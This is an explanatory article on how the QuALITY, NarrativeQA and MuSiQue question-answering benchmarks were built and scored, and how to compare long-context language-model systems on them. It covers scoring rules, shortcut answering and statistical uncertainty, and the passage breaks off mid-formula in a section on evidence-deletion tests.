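# What QuALITY, NarrativeQA and MuSiQue measure, and how to compare language-model systems on them without being misled

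## The three tests and the systems compared on them

QuALITY, NarrativeQA and MuSiQue are question-answering benchmarks, which are fixed sets of texts and questions with known answers that researchers use to compare language-model systems. NarrativeQA came out in 2017 and the other two in 2021, when most of the best language models could process only a few hundred words at a time. Current models can process a whole novel, but researchers still use the three tests to argue that one way of handling long texts works better than another.

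NarrativeQA's questions are about whole books and film scripts, and the answers are short, freely worded phrases. *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) gives the example "How is Oscar related to Dana?", about the script of *Ghostbusters II*. The reference answer, the one counted as correct, is "her son". In the passage the paper cites from the script, a character pulls faces at a baby called Oscar and compliments Dana on her kid, but the word "son" does not appear.

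*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) uses shorter texts, most of them science fiction stories, and gives four answer options for every question. For example, the right answer to a question about a character's greatest fear is "Being lost and alone". *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) uses multi-hop questions, which are meant to need several facts, each found with the help of the one before. To find out what currency people use where Billy Giles died, a reader has to learn that he died in Belfast, then that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and then what currency is used there.

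| Test | Year | Kind of text | Original length | Kind of question | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 2017 | Books and film scripts | About 60,000 tokens on average, 430,061 at most | Characters, events, places, reasons | Short free text |
| QuALITY | 2021 | English fiction, magazine articles and other non-fiction | 5,159 tokens on average, about 2,000 to 8,000 | Comprehension of the whole piece | One of four options |
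| MuSiQue | 2021 | 20 Wikipedia paragraphs | At most 300 words per paragraph | Multi-hop, two to four steps | Short phrase |

The tokens in the table are the words, parts of words and punctuation marks that a language model processes. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, 100 tokens are about 75 English words, though the count for the same text varies by model. Papers also count with different tools, so lengths from two papers are only roughly comparable.

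### Base models, systems and three ways to read

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, including its own response (Anthropic, *Context windows*). In 2017, Kočiský and colleagues wrote that the neural models of the time could not process a full story directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens for that model, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a context window of one million. The longest NarrativeQA story would now fit within either limit, even if a current model counted a third more tokens in it, or around 573,000.

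Even when a whole text fits in a model's context window, it can make sense to give the model only selected parts. Accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, according to Anthropic's own documentation. Longer prompts also cost more. At GPT-6 Astra's list price of $10 per million input tokens, a 60,000-token story costs 60 cents to read once. The longest story would cost about $8.60, because the rate doubles for prompts above 272,000 tokens. Reusing text that the model has already processed is much cheaper, which helps when there are many questions about one book.

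Whoever runs a test has to make that choice, so it helps to distinguish the base model from the system. The base model is the language model that reads text and writes the answer. The system is the base model together with the procedure that determines what text the model is given and in what steps. For example, the base model GPT-6 Astra is part of one system when it answers from the three passages that best match the question, and part of a different system when it answers from the whole book.

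*GraphReader* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) ran several such procedures on one base model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 with a 128,000-token context window. Its set-ups are a good guide to what people usually compare.

In full-context reading, the base model gets the whole document and the question in one prompt, so no text is lost beforehand if the document fits. When a document was too long, Li and colleagues kept the beginning and cut the rest, so the model could only guess at questions about the ending.

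Retrieval splits the document into chunks, scores each for similarity to the question, and gives the base model only the highest-scoring few. The score can be based on shared words, with rare words counting for more, as in BM25, one of the methods Li and colleagues used. It can also be based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a second model produces for the question and each chunk. The program then looks for chunks whose numbers are close to the question's. Kočiský and colleagues used a version of retrieval in 2017. They cut stories into 200-word chunks, ranked them by weighted word overlap, and joined the highest-ranked ones in story order. In one of Li and colleagues' set-ups, the base model received three chunks of up to 1,000 tokens each.

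Retrieval ranks the chunks before the language model has read any of them, so an essential chunk can rank low because it looks nothing like the question. The question about Billy Giles, for example, mentions neither Belfast nor Northern Ireland, so a paragraph on Northern Ireland's money shares little with it beyond the subject of currency.

An agent tries to get around this by searching in steps, with the base model choosing each step based on what it has found so far. GraphReader, built by Li and colleagues, is one such agent. Before it receives a question, its base model goes through the document in chunks of up to 2,000 tokens and writes out the individual facts in each, along with the important names and terms. The program then builds a graph of these terms, linking two terms if one appears in the other's facts. When a question comes, the base model drafts a plan, picks five terms to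 start searches from and reads the facts attached to them. It can open the original chunk behind a fact, add to its notes, move to a linked term or stop. Once every search has stopped, it answers from the notes.

Li and colleagues report that GraphReader, with a window of only 4,000 tokens, beats the same GPT-4 reading the full text. But that limit applies to each call to the model, and an agent makes many calls. On a different test, with texts averaging 358,300 tokens, GraphReader used 52,800 tokens per question. The token budget, the amount of text a system may show its base model for one question, can therefore be far larger than the window.

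### How answers turn into scores

The QuALITY score is accuracy, the share of questions for which the system picks the right option, and random guessing yields 25%. Pang and colleagues chose multiple choice partly because they doubted that automatic scores for free-text answers reflect how good the answers are. Their doubt turns out to be well founded, and both NarrativeQA and MuSiQue need such scores.

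The two most common rules have a standard form in Rajpurkar and colleagues' *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier reading test. Both ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match gives a point if the answer then equals a reference answer, and nothing otherwise. Token F1 measures word overlap and ignores word order. (The "tokens" here are ordinary words.) Precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

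F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a system answers the question about Oscar with "Oscar is her son", and the reference is "her son". The two are not identical, so exact match is 0. Two of the answer's four words are in the reference, so precision is 2/4. Both of the reference's words are in the answer, so recall is 2/2. F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. The answer is correct but loses a third of the marks because it is a full sentence. If a question has several references, the best match counts. The final score is the average over all questions, usually multiplied by 100.

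ROUGE-L, one of the original NarrativeQA measures, takes word order into account. It comes from Lin's *ROUGE* (2004), which introduced a set of measures for judging summaries against ones written by people. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the answer gives precision, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives recall. With equal weights, the two combine as in F1. *Out of the BLEU* (2022), a paper on measures for generated code, gives an example. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the answer "police kill the gunman" shares a subsequence of three words and scores 0.75, while "the gunman killed police" shares only two and scores 0.5. Token F1 gives the second answer a score of 1 because it contains exactly the same words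 as the reference.

For answers as short as those in NarrativeQA, order rarely matters and the two measures mostly agree. They also go wrong together, as some other possible answers to the question about Oscar show:

| Answer (reference: "her son") | Correct? | Exact match | Token F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| her son | yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Oscar is her son | yes | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
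| Dana's child | yes | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Oscar is not her son | no | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| her daughter | no | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

People lose marks this way too. When Kočiský and colleagues scored one human answer to each question against the other, the result was a ROUGE-L of only 57. On MuSiQue, Trivedi and colleagues measured a human F1 of 78, and on QuALITY human accuracy was 93.5%. A score of 60 would thus be a poor result on QuALITY and a little above the human figure on NarrativeQA. (Even that comparison flatters the machine slightly, since a system has two references to match and the human answer had one.)

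Many researchers have therefore turned to an LLM judge, a language model that reads the question, the reference and the answer and decides whether the answer agrees with the reference. Such a judge should accept "Dana's child" and reject "her daughter". Yan, in *Evaluating Long-Context Question & Answer Systems*, an overview for practitioners, notes that word-overlap scores correlate poorly with human judgement on question answering. He also cites a benchmark on novels where GPT-4's verdicts agreed closely with people's. But how strict a judge is depends on its prompt. Li and colleagues used two prompts, one strict and one lenient. Their judge was the same GPT-4 that had written many of the answers.

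In their results, GPT-4 reading NarrativeQA texts in full scored 11.5 by exact match, 29.4 by token F1, 63.5 by the strict judge and 77.0 by the lenient one. The scoring rule also changes how systems rank. ReadAgent, an agent that writes short summaries of a text's pages and then looks up the pages it needs, got an F1 of 18.9, slightly below the 20.5 for plain BM25 retrieval with three chunks. By the strict judge, ReadAgent was far ahead, 63.0 to 44.5. If the judge is even roughly right, choosing between the two by F1 alone would mean picking the worse system.

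### What a single score mixes together

A published score depends on five things: the scoring rule, the version of the test, the base model, the procedure used with it, and what the model had learned before it was given the document. Each can change the score substantially.

Scores listed under "QuALITY" in a table could come from different versions of the test. Li and colleagues also ran QuALITY as a free-text test, without the answer options, and GPT-4 scored 2.7 by exact match when it read the whole article. Random guessing scores 25% in the original multiple-choice format.

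NarrativeQA scores depend on both the reading model and the procedure used to supply it with text. In the original experiments, Kočiský and colleagues gave two neural models passages from the same kind of retrieval, and one reached a ROUGE-L of about 14 while the other reached about 6. Under Li and colleagues' strict judge, the same GPT-4 scored 29.5 with the single best BM25 chunk and 63.5 with the full text.

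Prior knowledge is the easiest to overlook. Kočiský and colleagues trained a small model to answer from the question alone. It got a ROUGE-L of 13, barely below the better of the two models given passages. The question-only model had learned only what answers to such questions tend to look like. A current base model may well have learned the book's plot in training, and Yan thinks these datasets are probably already in the training data.

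This matters because people usually read a score as a measure of one ingredient, when all five produce it together. A paper that proposes a retrieval method presents its score as evidence for the method, and someone choosing a base model takes the same number as evidence about the model. Either reading can be right, but only for a difference between two scores where the other four ingredients stayed the same. The gap between 29.5 and 63.5 meets that condition about as well as published results do. If you compare the 63.5 with a NarrativeQA score from another paper, with another judge and a newer model, you can't tell what the difference measures.

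## How QuALITY and NarrativeQA were made and what a correct answer shows

Even a clean comparison between two scores measures only what the questions test, which depends on what the question writers read. NarrativeQA's writers read only a plot summary, not the book, while QuALITY's writers read the whole text and earned a bonus for questions that other people failed to answer by searching it.

### NarrativeQA: questions written from summaries

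Kočiský and colleagues were reacting to earlier reading tests, in which a single sentence was usually enough to answer a question. They suspected this came from how people wrote the questions. Someone with a passage in front of them tends to turn one sentence into a question, so the answer sits in one place, often in nearly the same words, and a program can find it by matching words.

To avoid this, the NarrativeQA team kept the full documents from the people writing the questions. The team took books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and film scripts from various websites, and matched them by title to plot summaries on Wikipedia. Human annotators then checked the matches, because a book and its film version can share a title. This left 1,567 stories, about half of them books. (The paper's tables add up to 1,572.) More stories were available, but the team had no summaries to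 match them.

Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, wrote ten questions with answers from each summary they received. They were told to imagine testing students who had read the full story but not the summary. They had to use their own words, and the website stopped them from copying. This produced about 30 questions per summary and 46,765 in all. Workers then judged whether each question could be answered from the summary and, if it could, wrote the second reference answer. They judged 2.3% of the questions unanswerable.

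A summary has about 650 tokens and the story behind it about 60,000, so one sentence of the summary can cover events far apart in the story. One question about the script of *Jacob's Ladder* is which injury kills Jacob. An attacker stabs him with a bayonet early in the script, but a doctor gives him up for dead only at the end, so a reader needs both scenes to know that the wound was fatal.

The summaries and stories also differ in wording. About 44% of the reference answers appear word for word in the summary, but only 30% appear in the story. One of the 2017 models, which answered by copying a stretch of text, reached a ROUGE-L of 36 when it read the summaries and 6 when it read passages from the full stories. Kočiský and colleagues suspect that the lack of shared wording hurt it badly, so the design worked as they intended against the matching methods of the time.

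Some NarrativeQA questions can still be answered from one paragraph. For example, one question about the novel *Armageddon 2419 A.D.* is in what year Rogers awoke from his long sleep. A single paragraph of the story gives the year, and so does the title. Kočiský and colleagues looked through the questions for three film scripts and report that most needed several paragraphs and some needed separate parts of the script. Three scripts are a small sample of the test's 1,567 stories, and the average score doesn't distinguish the questions that need distant scenes from those that need one paragraph.

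### Side effects of using summaries

A plot summary mostly covers who did what, and so do NarrativeQA's questions. About 61% begin with "what" or "who", and under 10% begin with "why". The answers average 4.7 tokens. When Pang and colleagues introduced QuALITY, they complained that few NarrativeQA questions ask for the kind of explanation that would show whether a reader had followed the story.

They also point out that the sources are usually famous. The method more or less guarantees this, since a story could enter the test only if Wikipedia had a summary of its plot. If a model was trained on Wikipedia, its training data may even include the summary the question writer used.

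A question can also fit the summary but not the text. *L-Eval* (An, Gong and colleagues, 2023), a hand-corrected collection of long-text tests, reports NarrativeQA questions whose main character never appears in the document, but doesn't give a number. A system can get such a question right only from memory or by luck, so a few of these slightly favour models that already know the plot.

The human baseline has a similar problem. The ROUGE-L of 57 comes from people who had read the summary, so a higher score doesn't show that a system answers better than people who have read the book. After 60,000 tokens, a reader may have forgotten a detail that someone who read a one-page summary remembers, or may describe it in words that neither reference answer uses.

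### QuALITY: questions that resist searching

Pang and colleagues wanted the question writers to read each text in full, so they chose shorter texts. QuALITY has 381 texts, none longer than 7,759 tokens. Of these, 285 are stories from Project Gutenberg, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, 66 are articles from the magazine *Slate*, and 30 are other non-fiction.

Around 40% of the Gutenberg stories were originally much longer, and Pang and colleagues cut them to at most 6,000 words, checking that the cut didn't fall in the middle of a paragraph. A system that reads the full QuALITY passage for one of these roughly one hundred stories has read only part of the original.

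The team chose the 22 freelance writers after a paid trial. Most had a degree or work experience in literature or teaching. Two writers worked on each text, and each wrote ten questions. They earned $12.50 per text, plus $1.20 for every question that met three conditions. Most of the people who later read the text had to agree with the writer's answer, most had to find the question clear and answerable, and most of a separate group working under a time limit had to answer it incorrectly. On average, 4.2 of a writer's ten questions earned the bonus.

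In the timed check, which Pang and colleagues call speed validation, five people try each question. They read the question and the options without the text, for as long as they like. Then the text appears, and they have 40 seconds to skim it or search it for keywords. When it disappears, they have five more seconds to choose. If most choose wrongly, the question belongs to the HARD half of the test.

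In the other check, people read the text without a time limit and then answered its questions. Three people answered each training question, and five answered each question in the development and test sets. Pang and colleagues kept a question only if a majority chose the same answer and most of them considered the question unambiguous. They kept 6,737 of 7,620 questions, and 3,360 of those are HARD.

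HARD therefore means that most people couldn't find the answer in 40 seconds, and the difficulty of doing so changed during the project. The timed workers got 39.5% of the questions right in the first round and 58.4% in the last, probably because they had found better ways to search. Their accuracy rose even though the writers were given feedback and bonuses to make the questions harder. Some first-round HARD questions would probably have been EASY in the last round.

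The questions did come out different from NarrativeQA's:

| | NarrativeQA | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| What the question writers read | Plot summary | Whole passage |
| Texts | 1,567 | 381 |
| Questions | 46,765 | 6,737 |
| "What" questions | 38% | 42% |
| "Who" questions | 23% | 4% |
| "Why" questions | 10% | 25% |
| Human baseline | ROUGE-L of 57, from people who had read the summary | 93.5% accuracy, from a vote of three people who had read the passage |

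Question words are a crude guide to what a question requires, since "what" can ask for a name or for the moral of a story. Pang and colleagues therefore sorted 500 QuALITY questions by what a reader has to work out. One typical question asks how Meredith feels about the rest of the crew. About a third of the questions ask for the best description of a person or situation, 31% ask for a cause or reason, and 28% call for interpretation. Only 5.6% ask which person is involved. Some questions fit more than one category. The sorting is approximate because the researchers read the questions and options but not the full passages.

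A program that always picks the option with the most words in common with the article gets 26.6% of questions right, barely more than guessing would.

To measure human accuracy, Pang and colleagues gave 367 questions on 20 passages to people who hadn't worked on those passages before. Three people answered each question. The human score of 93.5% is the accuracy of their majority vote, which was right on 97.0% of the EASY questions and 89.1% of the HARD ones. A single reader would probably score a little lower. In the earlier untimed check, individual workers agreed with the official answer 91.2% of the time, and their own votes had helped decide that answer.

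The best system of 2021, DeBERTaV3-large, scored 55.4%. It is a small model by current standards, and it read about 300 words chosen for their similarity to the question. The same model scored 43.3% without any text. A model that read up to 4,096 tokens of the article scored 39.5%. The paper's main result was the 38-point gap between the best system and humans, but nobody would use these models for this task today.

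### Does a QuALITY question need the whole text?

Pang and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that QuALITY questions require reasoning over the full passage. If that conclusion is right, a high score shows that a system can understand a long text as a whole.

After each question, the untimed workers estimated how much of the passage someone needed to answer it. They could choose a sentence or two, a long paragraph or two, at least a third of the passage, or most or all of it. They chose a third or more in 26.1% of ratings for HARD questions and 21.7% for EASY ones. By their estimates, about three quarters of the HARD questions need less than a third of the passage.

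Those estimates are not very reliable. Workers who had read the same story often disagreed about how much of it a question required. Their agreement, as Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The ratings therefore can't identify which questions need the whole text, and the 26.1% figure could easily be wrong. Still, they don't show that most questions need the whole passage. The HARD and EASY ratings also differ little, which suggests that speed validation mainly selected questions whose answers are hard to search for.

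Pang and colleagues' main argument rests on an experiment with ideal excerpts. They ranked the sentences of each article by similarity to the correct answer, which a real system wouldn't know. They then gave a model the top-ranked sentences, up to 300 words or about 8% of an average passage, along with the question and the options. The highest score was 78.3%, which was 15 points below human accuracy, so they concluded that good excerpts aren't enough.

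The conclusion doesn't follow, because the models were weak readers and may have failed even when the 300 words they were given were enough to answer the question. To show that the rest of the text was necessary, the experiment would need a reader that does well whenever the excerpt is sufficient.

The 78.3% isn't evidence for the opposite view either, because the excerpts leak the answer. Sentences chosen for their resemblance to option C will usually resemble C more than they resemble the other options, and a model can learn to pick the best match without understanding the story. The results suggest that this happened. RoBERTa-base, one of the smaller models in the comparison, got the top score after training on QuALITY. With excerpts chosen by the question, it got 40.0%. With excerpts chosen by the answer, it did almost as well on the HARD half (77.7%) as on the full set. Models trained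 only on RACE, a test with much shorter passages, had presumably not learned to pick the best match, and they got between 52% and 60% with excerpts chosen by the answer. Pang and colleagues warn against using these figures in ordinary comparisons.

An and colleagues came to the opposite view while correcting 202 QuALITY questions for L-Eval. They found that most of the questions can be answered from paragraphs extracted from the text. They don't say how many or how they decided, so this is an impression from going through the questions by hand, not a measurement. They also added a few questions meant to depend more on the whole text, such as how many words the story contains. Answering that one requires the entire text but no understanding of the story, which shows how hard it is to write a question that needs both.

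A stronger model gives better evidence. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (Laitenberger, Manning and Liu, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 91.2% on the development set with the full passage, 81.7% with 1,000 tokens of retrieved text (about a sixth of an average passage), and 74.1% with 500 tokens. With 1,000 tokens found by ordinary retrieval, GPT-4o therefore scored higher than the 2021 models did with excerpts chosen using the correct answer. So at least part of the 15-point gap in 2021 was due to the models.

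This doesn't mean the questions can each be answered from one part of the passage, because the retrieved snippets, of at most 100 tokens each, could come from anywhere in it. A question about how a character changes may need only three sentences, but from three different scenes. GPT-4o would also have got some of the 81.7% right without any text.

Most QuALITY questions therefore seem answerable from extracted paragraphs, provided that the paragraphs can come from several places in the text, and the claim about whole-text understanding is too strong. GPT-4o scored 9.5 points higher with the full passage than with 1,000 tokens, so the rest of the text made the difference for roughly one question in ten. A good QuALITY score is decent evidence that a system found the relevant parts of a story and could tell the right interpretation from three plausible wrong ones, but much weaker evidence that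 it understood the story as a whole.

### How much room is left at the top

GPT-4o's 91.2% is 2.3 points below the human vote, and happens to equal the rate at which individual workers agreed with the official answers. Whether a gap of 2.3 points means anything depends on the number of questions behind each score. For a score s, written as a fraction, on n questions, the standard error is roughly

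standard error = √(s × (1 − s) / n)

The standard error is 1.3 points for the human score, which is based on 367 questions, and 0.6 points for GPT-4o's score, which is based on the 2,086 questions of the development set. The standard error of the difference is the square root of 1.3² + 0.6², or about 1.4 points. The gap of 2.3 points is less than twice that, so it could be due to chance. The true uncertainty is larger, because the human score comes from only 20 passages and questions about the same passage tend to be easy or difficult together.

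A test can still be useful after models reach human level, because their scores can still differ from each other. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, calls a test saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest that any model reaches. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and much stronger models have come out since, so the top scores on QuALITY are probably close together now. Confirming this would require scores from several current models tested under the same conditions.

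By the same formula, two systems that score around 91% on the development set have to differ by about 1.7 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. This treats the two scores as independent, and comparing the systems question by question is usually more sensitive. Akhtar and colleagues replace n with its square root so that a few huge tests don't dominate their study. Their version would require a gap of about 12 points, which is too strict for comparing two systems on one test.

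A score of 91.2% leaves 8.8 points to gain, some of which are probably out of reach. In the human sample, annotators considered 1.5% of the questions unanswerable or ambiguous, and the majority of three careful readers disagreed with the official answer on 6.5%. A system that improves from 94% to 97% may be reading better than the people who set the answers, or it may be picking up their habits, and the total score doesn't show which. GPT-4o missed about 184 development questions, and reviewing them by hand would probably show more clearly how much improvement is still possible than another half-point gain from a newer model. The HARD half is worth reporting separately because it leaves somewhat more room for improvement, with human accuracy at 89.1%.

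High scores on QuALITY have far more room to fall than to rise, and several papers from 2026 use it to measure how much accuracy a system loses. *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026) uses it as the default test for compressing the internal record that a model keeps of a text it has read. The experiments include small models such as Qwen3-4B, and the score before compression is 71.1%. The test measures how far the score falls from that starting point, so it doesn't matter that stronger models are near the ceiling. *Cartridges++* (2026), also about compression, uses a fixed set of 357 questions on 20 articles. With so few questions, two systems scoring near 91% would have to differ by about 4.2 points to be told apart, so the test detects only fairly large losses. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) tests whether small sets of added weights can store a document, using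 QuALITY's 115 development articles and a version of NarrativeQA cut to 40 shorter stories.

*PEEK* (2026), which is about agents that answer many questions on one long text, considered QuALITY but dropped it because the articles fit easily into one model call and even small models score over 70%. That objection is fair for a paper that aims to show the benefit of an elaborate procedure, since giving the model the whole article costs little and already gets a 2024 model to about the human level. If an agent scores 92% on QuALITY, that shows its procedure loses little of the information needed to answer the questions, but not that the procedure is necessary.

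## How MuSiQue builds multi-hop questions and whether models need every step

Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue because models could answer many questions in HotpotQA, an earlier multi-hop test, from a single paragraph. Each HotpotQA question comes with ten Wikipedia paragraphs. Crowd workers wrote the question so that a reader should need two of these paragraphs, the gold evidence. A program picked the other eight, the distractors, because they share words with the question.

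*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) describes a question that asks for the former name of the animal that a reserve in the Congo protects. A reader is meant to find the paragraph on the reserve, learn that the animal is the bonobo, and then look up the bonobo's old name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer there without reading about the reserve.

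To see how common this was, Min and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model of the time, to read each paragraph separately and answer from the most promising one. It couldn't combine two paragraphs, but it got an F1 of 67.1, close to the 69.8 of the best system in their comparison. People also did well with a paragraph missing. On 200 questions that link two paragraphs, graduate students scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs, and a different group scored 82.1 without one of the gold paragraphs. Min and colleagues also checked 100 such questions by hand and found that only 27 needed both paragraphs. In 35 the distractors were too weak, as with the bonobo, and in 26 part of the question was enough to find the answer.

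A year later, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, called this disconnected reasoning, meaning that the model doesn't use what it learns from one piece of evidence to find or use another. For example, the question "Which country became independent in the year the Cold War started?" is meant to make a model find the year, 1947, and then look for a country that became independent in 1947. But a model can ignore the year and look for any country becoming independent. If the paragraphs mention only India, it still gets the right answer.

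The researchers also measured how often a model can answer correctly without connecting facts. For a question with two gold paragraphs, the model answers once without the first and once without the second, and they score the answer it is more confident in. If that answer is right, the model reached it without seeing both paragraphs together. With more gold paragraphs, they repeat the test for every way of dividing the paragraphs into two groups (seven ways for four paragraphs), and one success is enough to show that the model didn't need them all together. XLNet, a strong model in 2020, scored 72 on HotpotQA, and by this measure only about 18 of those points came from connecting facts.

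### When a shortcut pays

The MuSiQue paper has an argument for why this gets worse as questions get longer. If a model gets any single step right with probability p, and its errors at different steps are independent, it gets all k steps right with probability at most p^k. Suppose it can also answer the last step without the results of the earlier ones, with probability r.

If p is 0.9, the intended route works with probability 0.81 for two steps, 0.73 for three and 0.66 for four. A shortcut with r = 0.7 is worse than the intended route for two or three steps but better for four. A model trained on four-step questions like these would do best by learning the shortcut. Adding steps to a question therefore doesn't make it a better test of multi-step reasoning unless the last step is hard to answer alone. Trivedi and colleagues set out to write questions for which r is smaller than p^k.

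### From single questions to chains

MuSiQue starts from single-step questions in five existing datasets based on Wikipedia, where each question comes with a paragraph and an answer. Errors multiply when questions are chained, so MuSiQue first removes questions that none of five trained models could get even partly right, since those are probably mistakes.

Two questions in the collection can form a pair if the answer to the first is a named person, place or thing that the second mentions. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, so it can be paired with "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" to make "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The two questions must come from different paragraphs, and the final answer must not appear in the first question.

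Most such pairs have the bonobo problem, so Trivedi and colleagues defined a test that every chain should pass, the MuSiQue condition:

M(qᵢ with aⱼ masked; C) ≠ aᵢ, for every link from a question qⱼ to a question qᵢ

M(qᵢ; no text) ≠ aᵢ, for every question qᵢ

M is a strong trained model, C is the set of paragraphs, and aᵢ is the answer to the single-step question qᵢ. The first line requires M to fail on "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" when "Sam Nujoma" is blanked out, even if M is given the paragraphs. The second line requires M to also fail on each complete single-step question when it is given no paragraphs.

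M was Longformer-Large, a 2020 model that could take in longer texts than most. For the first question in a pair, the researchers gave it no paragraphs and kept the question if the model's average F1 was below 0.5. For the second, they masked the linking name and supplied the gold paragraph with nine distractors. They kept that question if the average F1 was at most 0.25, or at most 0.75 when the model didn't reliably identify the gold paragraph. About 75% of first questions passed, but only 26.5% of second questions did, so roughly three out of four unfiltered second questions could be answered without the first.

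The surviving pairs link up into chains of two to four steps, some straight and some with two branches that meet. One of the four-step questions asks when Napoleon occupied a certain city. The question doesn't name the city, but describes it as the place where a woman died whose daughter had made the Louis XVI style fashionable at court. Its steps are:

1. Who brought Louis XVI style to the court? Marie Antoinette.
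2. Who was Marie Antoinette's mother? Maria Theresa.
3. In what city did Maria Theresa die? Vienna.
4. When did Napoleon occupy Vienna? 1805.

With the city masked, the last step becomes "When did Napoleon occupy ___?" If only one paragraph described Napoleon occupying a city, a model could copy the date from it and skip everything about Marie Antoinette.

Seventeen crowd workers, chosen from 100 who tried out, turned the chains into natural questions. They first checked that each link referred to the same person or thing, and rejected about 8%.

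Each question then got 20 paragraphs, two to four of them gold. The distractors were found by searching with the text of the question's steps, minus the intermediate answers. Each distractor is also a gold paragraph for some other single-step question in the collection, so a model can't identify the real evidence by the kind of paragraph it is.

The researchers also tried to keep every single-step question, answer and paragraph in the training set out of the development and test sets. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that only 22 of the 19,938 training questions match a development question or one of its steps. The development set has 2,417 questions, of which 1,252 have two steps, 760 have three and 405 have four.

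Each question also has an unanswerable version, with the same wording but with the answer to one of the steps missing from all 20 paragraphs. The model has to recognise that this version can't be answered, and it gets no points for the pair unless it judges both versions correctly. The dataset with both versions is called MuSiQue-Full, and the one with only the answerable questions is called MuSiQue-Ans. A MuSiQue score normally refers to MuSiQue-Ans.

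### The evidence from 2021

Trivedi and colleagues compared MuSiQue with HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, another multi-hop test, using training sets of about the same size. All the figures are F1:

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| Model that sees only the question | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
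| Model that sees only the paragraphs | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| People, most common of three answers | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| People, best of three answers | 91.8 | 89.0 | 88.6 |

The human figures come from 125 questions per test. The best model of the time scored 49.8 on MuSiQue.

That model answered step by step and scored 57.9 on two-step questions, 47.9 on three-step questions and 28.1 on four-step questions. A success rate of 75% per step would produce roughly these scores. A model that answered in one go scored about 42 however many steps there were, which suggests that it wasn't following the steps.

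Removing parts of the procedure shows how much each contributed. Without the filter on pairs, the one-paragraph model scored 59.2 instead of 32.0, though the comparison isn't exact because a model wrote the questions for that experiment. With distractors from all of Wikipedia, it scored 41.7. Separating training and test questions mattered most. With an ordinary random split, the one-paragraph model scored 85.1 and a model that never saw the question scored 69.5, presumably because so many of the paragraphs and answers had appeared in training.

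The procedure worked as designed on the models of 2021, but their low shortcut scores are a little misleading because those models did badly on MuSiQue in every way. The model behind the disconnected-reasoning score got 47.3 on MuSiQue under normal conditions and 37.8 without connecting facts, which is 80% of its normal score. On 2WikiMultihopQA the corresponding scores are 79.5 and 63.4, which is also 80%. This comparison is rough, since questions with more steps can be divided in more ways and so offer more chances to succeed. MuSiQue was clearly harder, but the comparison gives no reason to think that a correct answer on it was better evidence of connected reasoning than a correct answer on 2WikiMultihopQA.

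The twins made shortcuts much less effective. On the test set, the one-paragraph model fell from 35.7 on MuSiQue-Ans to 2.3 on MuSiQue-Full, while the best full model fell from 52.3 to 34.8.

### Where the guarantee stops

The MuSiQue condition depends on the model M, which was Longformer, a small model from 2020. A model with better reading comprehension or more stored knowledge may be able to shortcut questions that Longformer couldn't. Min and colleagues had already seen this problem with HotpotQA. When they chose new distractors to make their one-paragraph model fail, its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but training it on questions with the new kind of distractor raised the score to 60.1.

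The condition holds only for most questions, even by its own standard. Trivedi and colleagues repeated the filtering on the finished development set, with models trained on the final data, and 87.7% of first questions and 79.0% of second questions passed. That is far better than the 26.5% they started from, but about a fifth of the second questions were still answerable without the first.

For simplicity, MuSiQue enforced the second line of the condition, the one about answering without any text, only for the first question in each pair. Every question in a chain except the last comes first in some pair, so only the last step is unprotected. A model that has got as far as Vienna may already know that Napoleon occupied it in 1805, and then it doesn't need the fourth paragraph. This was a small worry for a Longformer, but current models know a great deal about most subjects with a Wikipedia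 page.

### Deleting the evidence one paragraph at a time

*REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether current models need the gold evidence by deleting it. The model gets each question with all its paragraphs, and again with one gold paragraph deleted, repeated for each gold paragraph in turn. As a control, the researchers delete the same amount of text, to within five tokens or 5%, from paragraphs that aren't gold. If a model does badly without a gold paragraph but well in the control, the cause is the loss of that particular evidence rather than the loss of text in general.

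Their measure is the Behavioral Necessity Rate, or BNR:

BNR = (1/|I⁺|) × Σᵢ [ (1/|Hᵢ|) × Σₕ (1 − Dᵢₕ) ]

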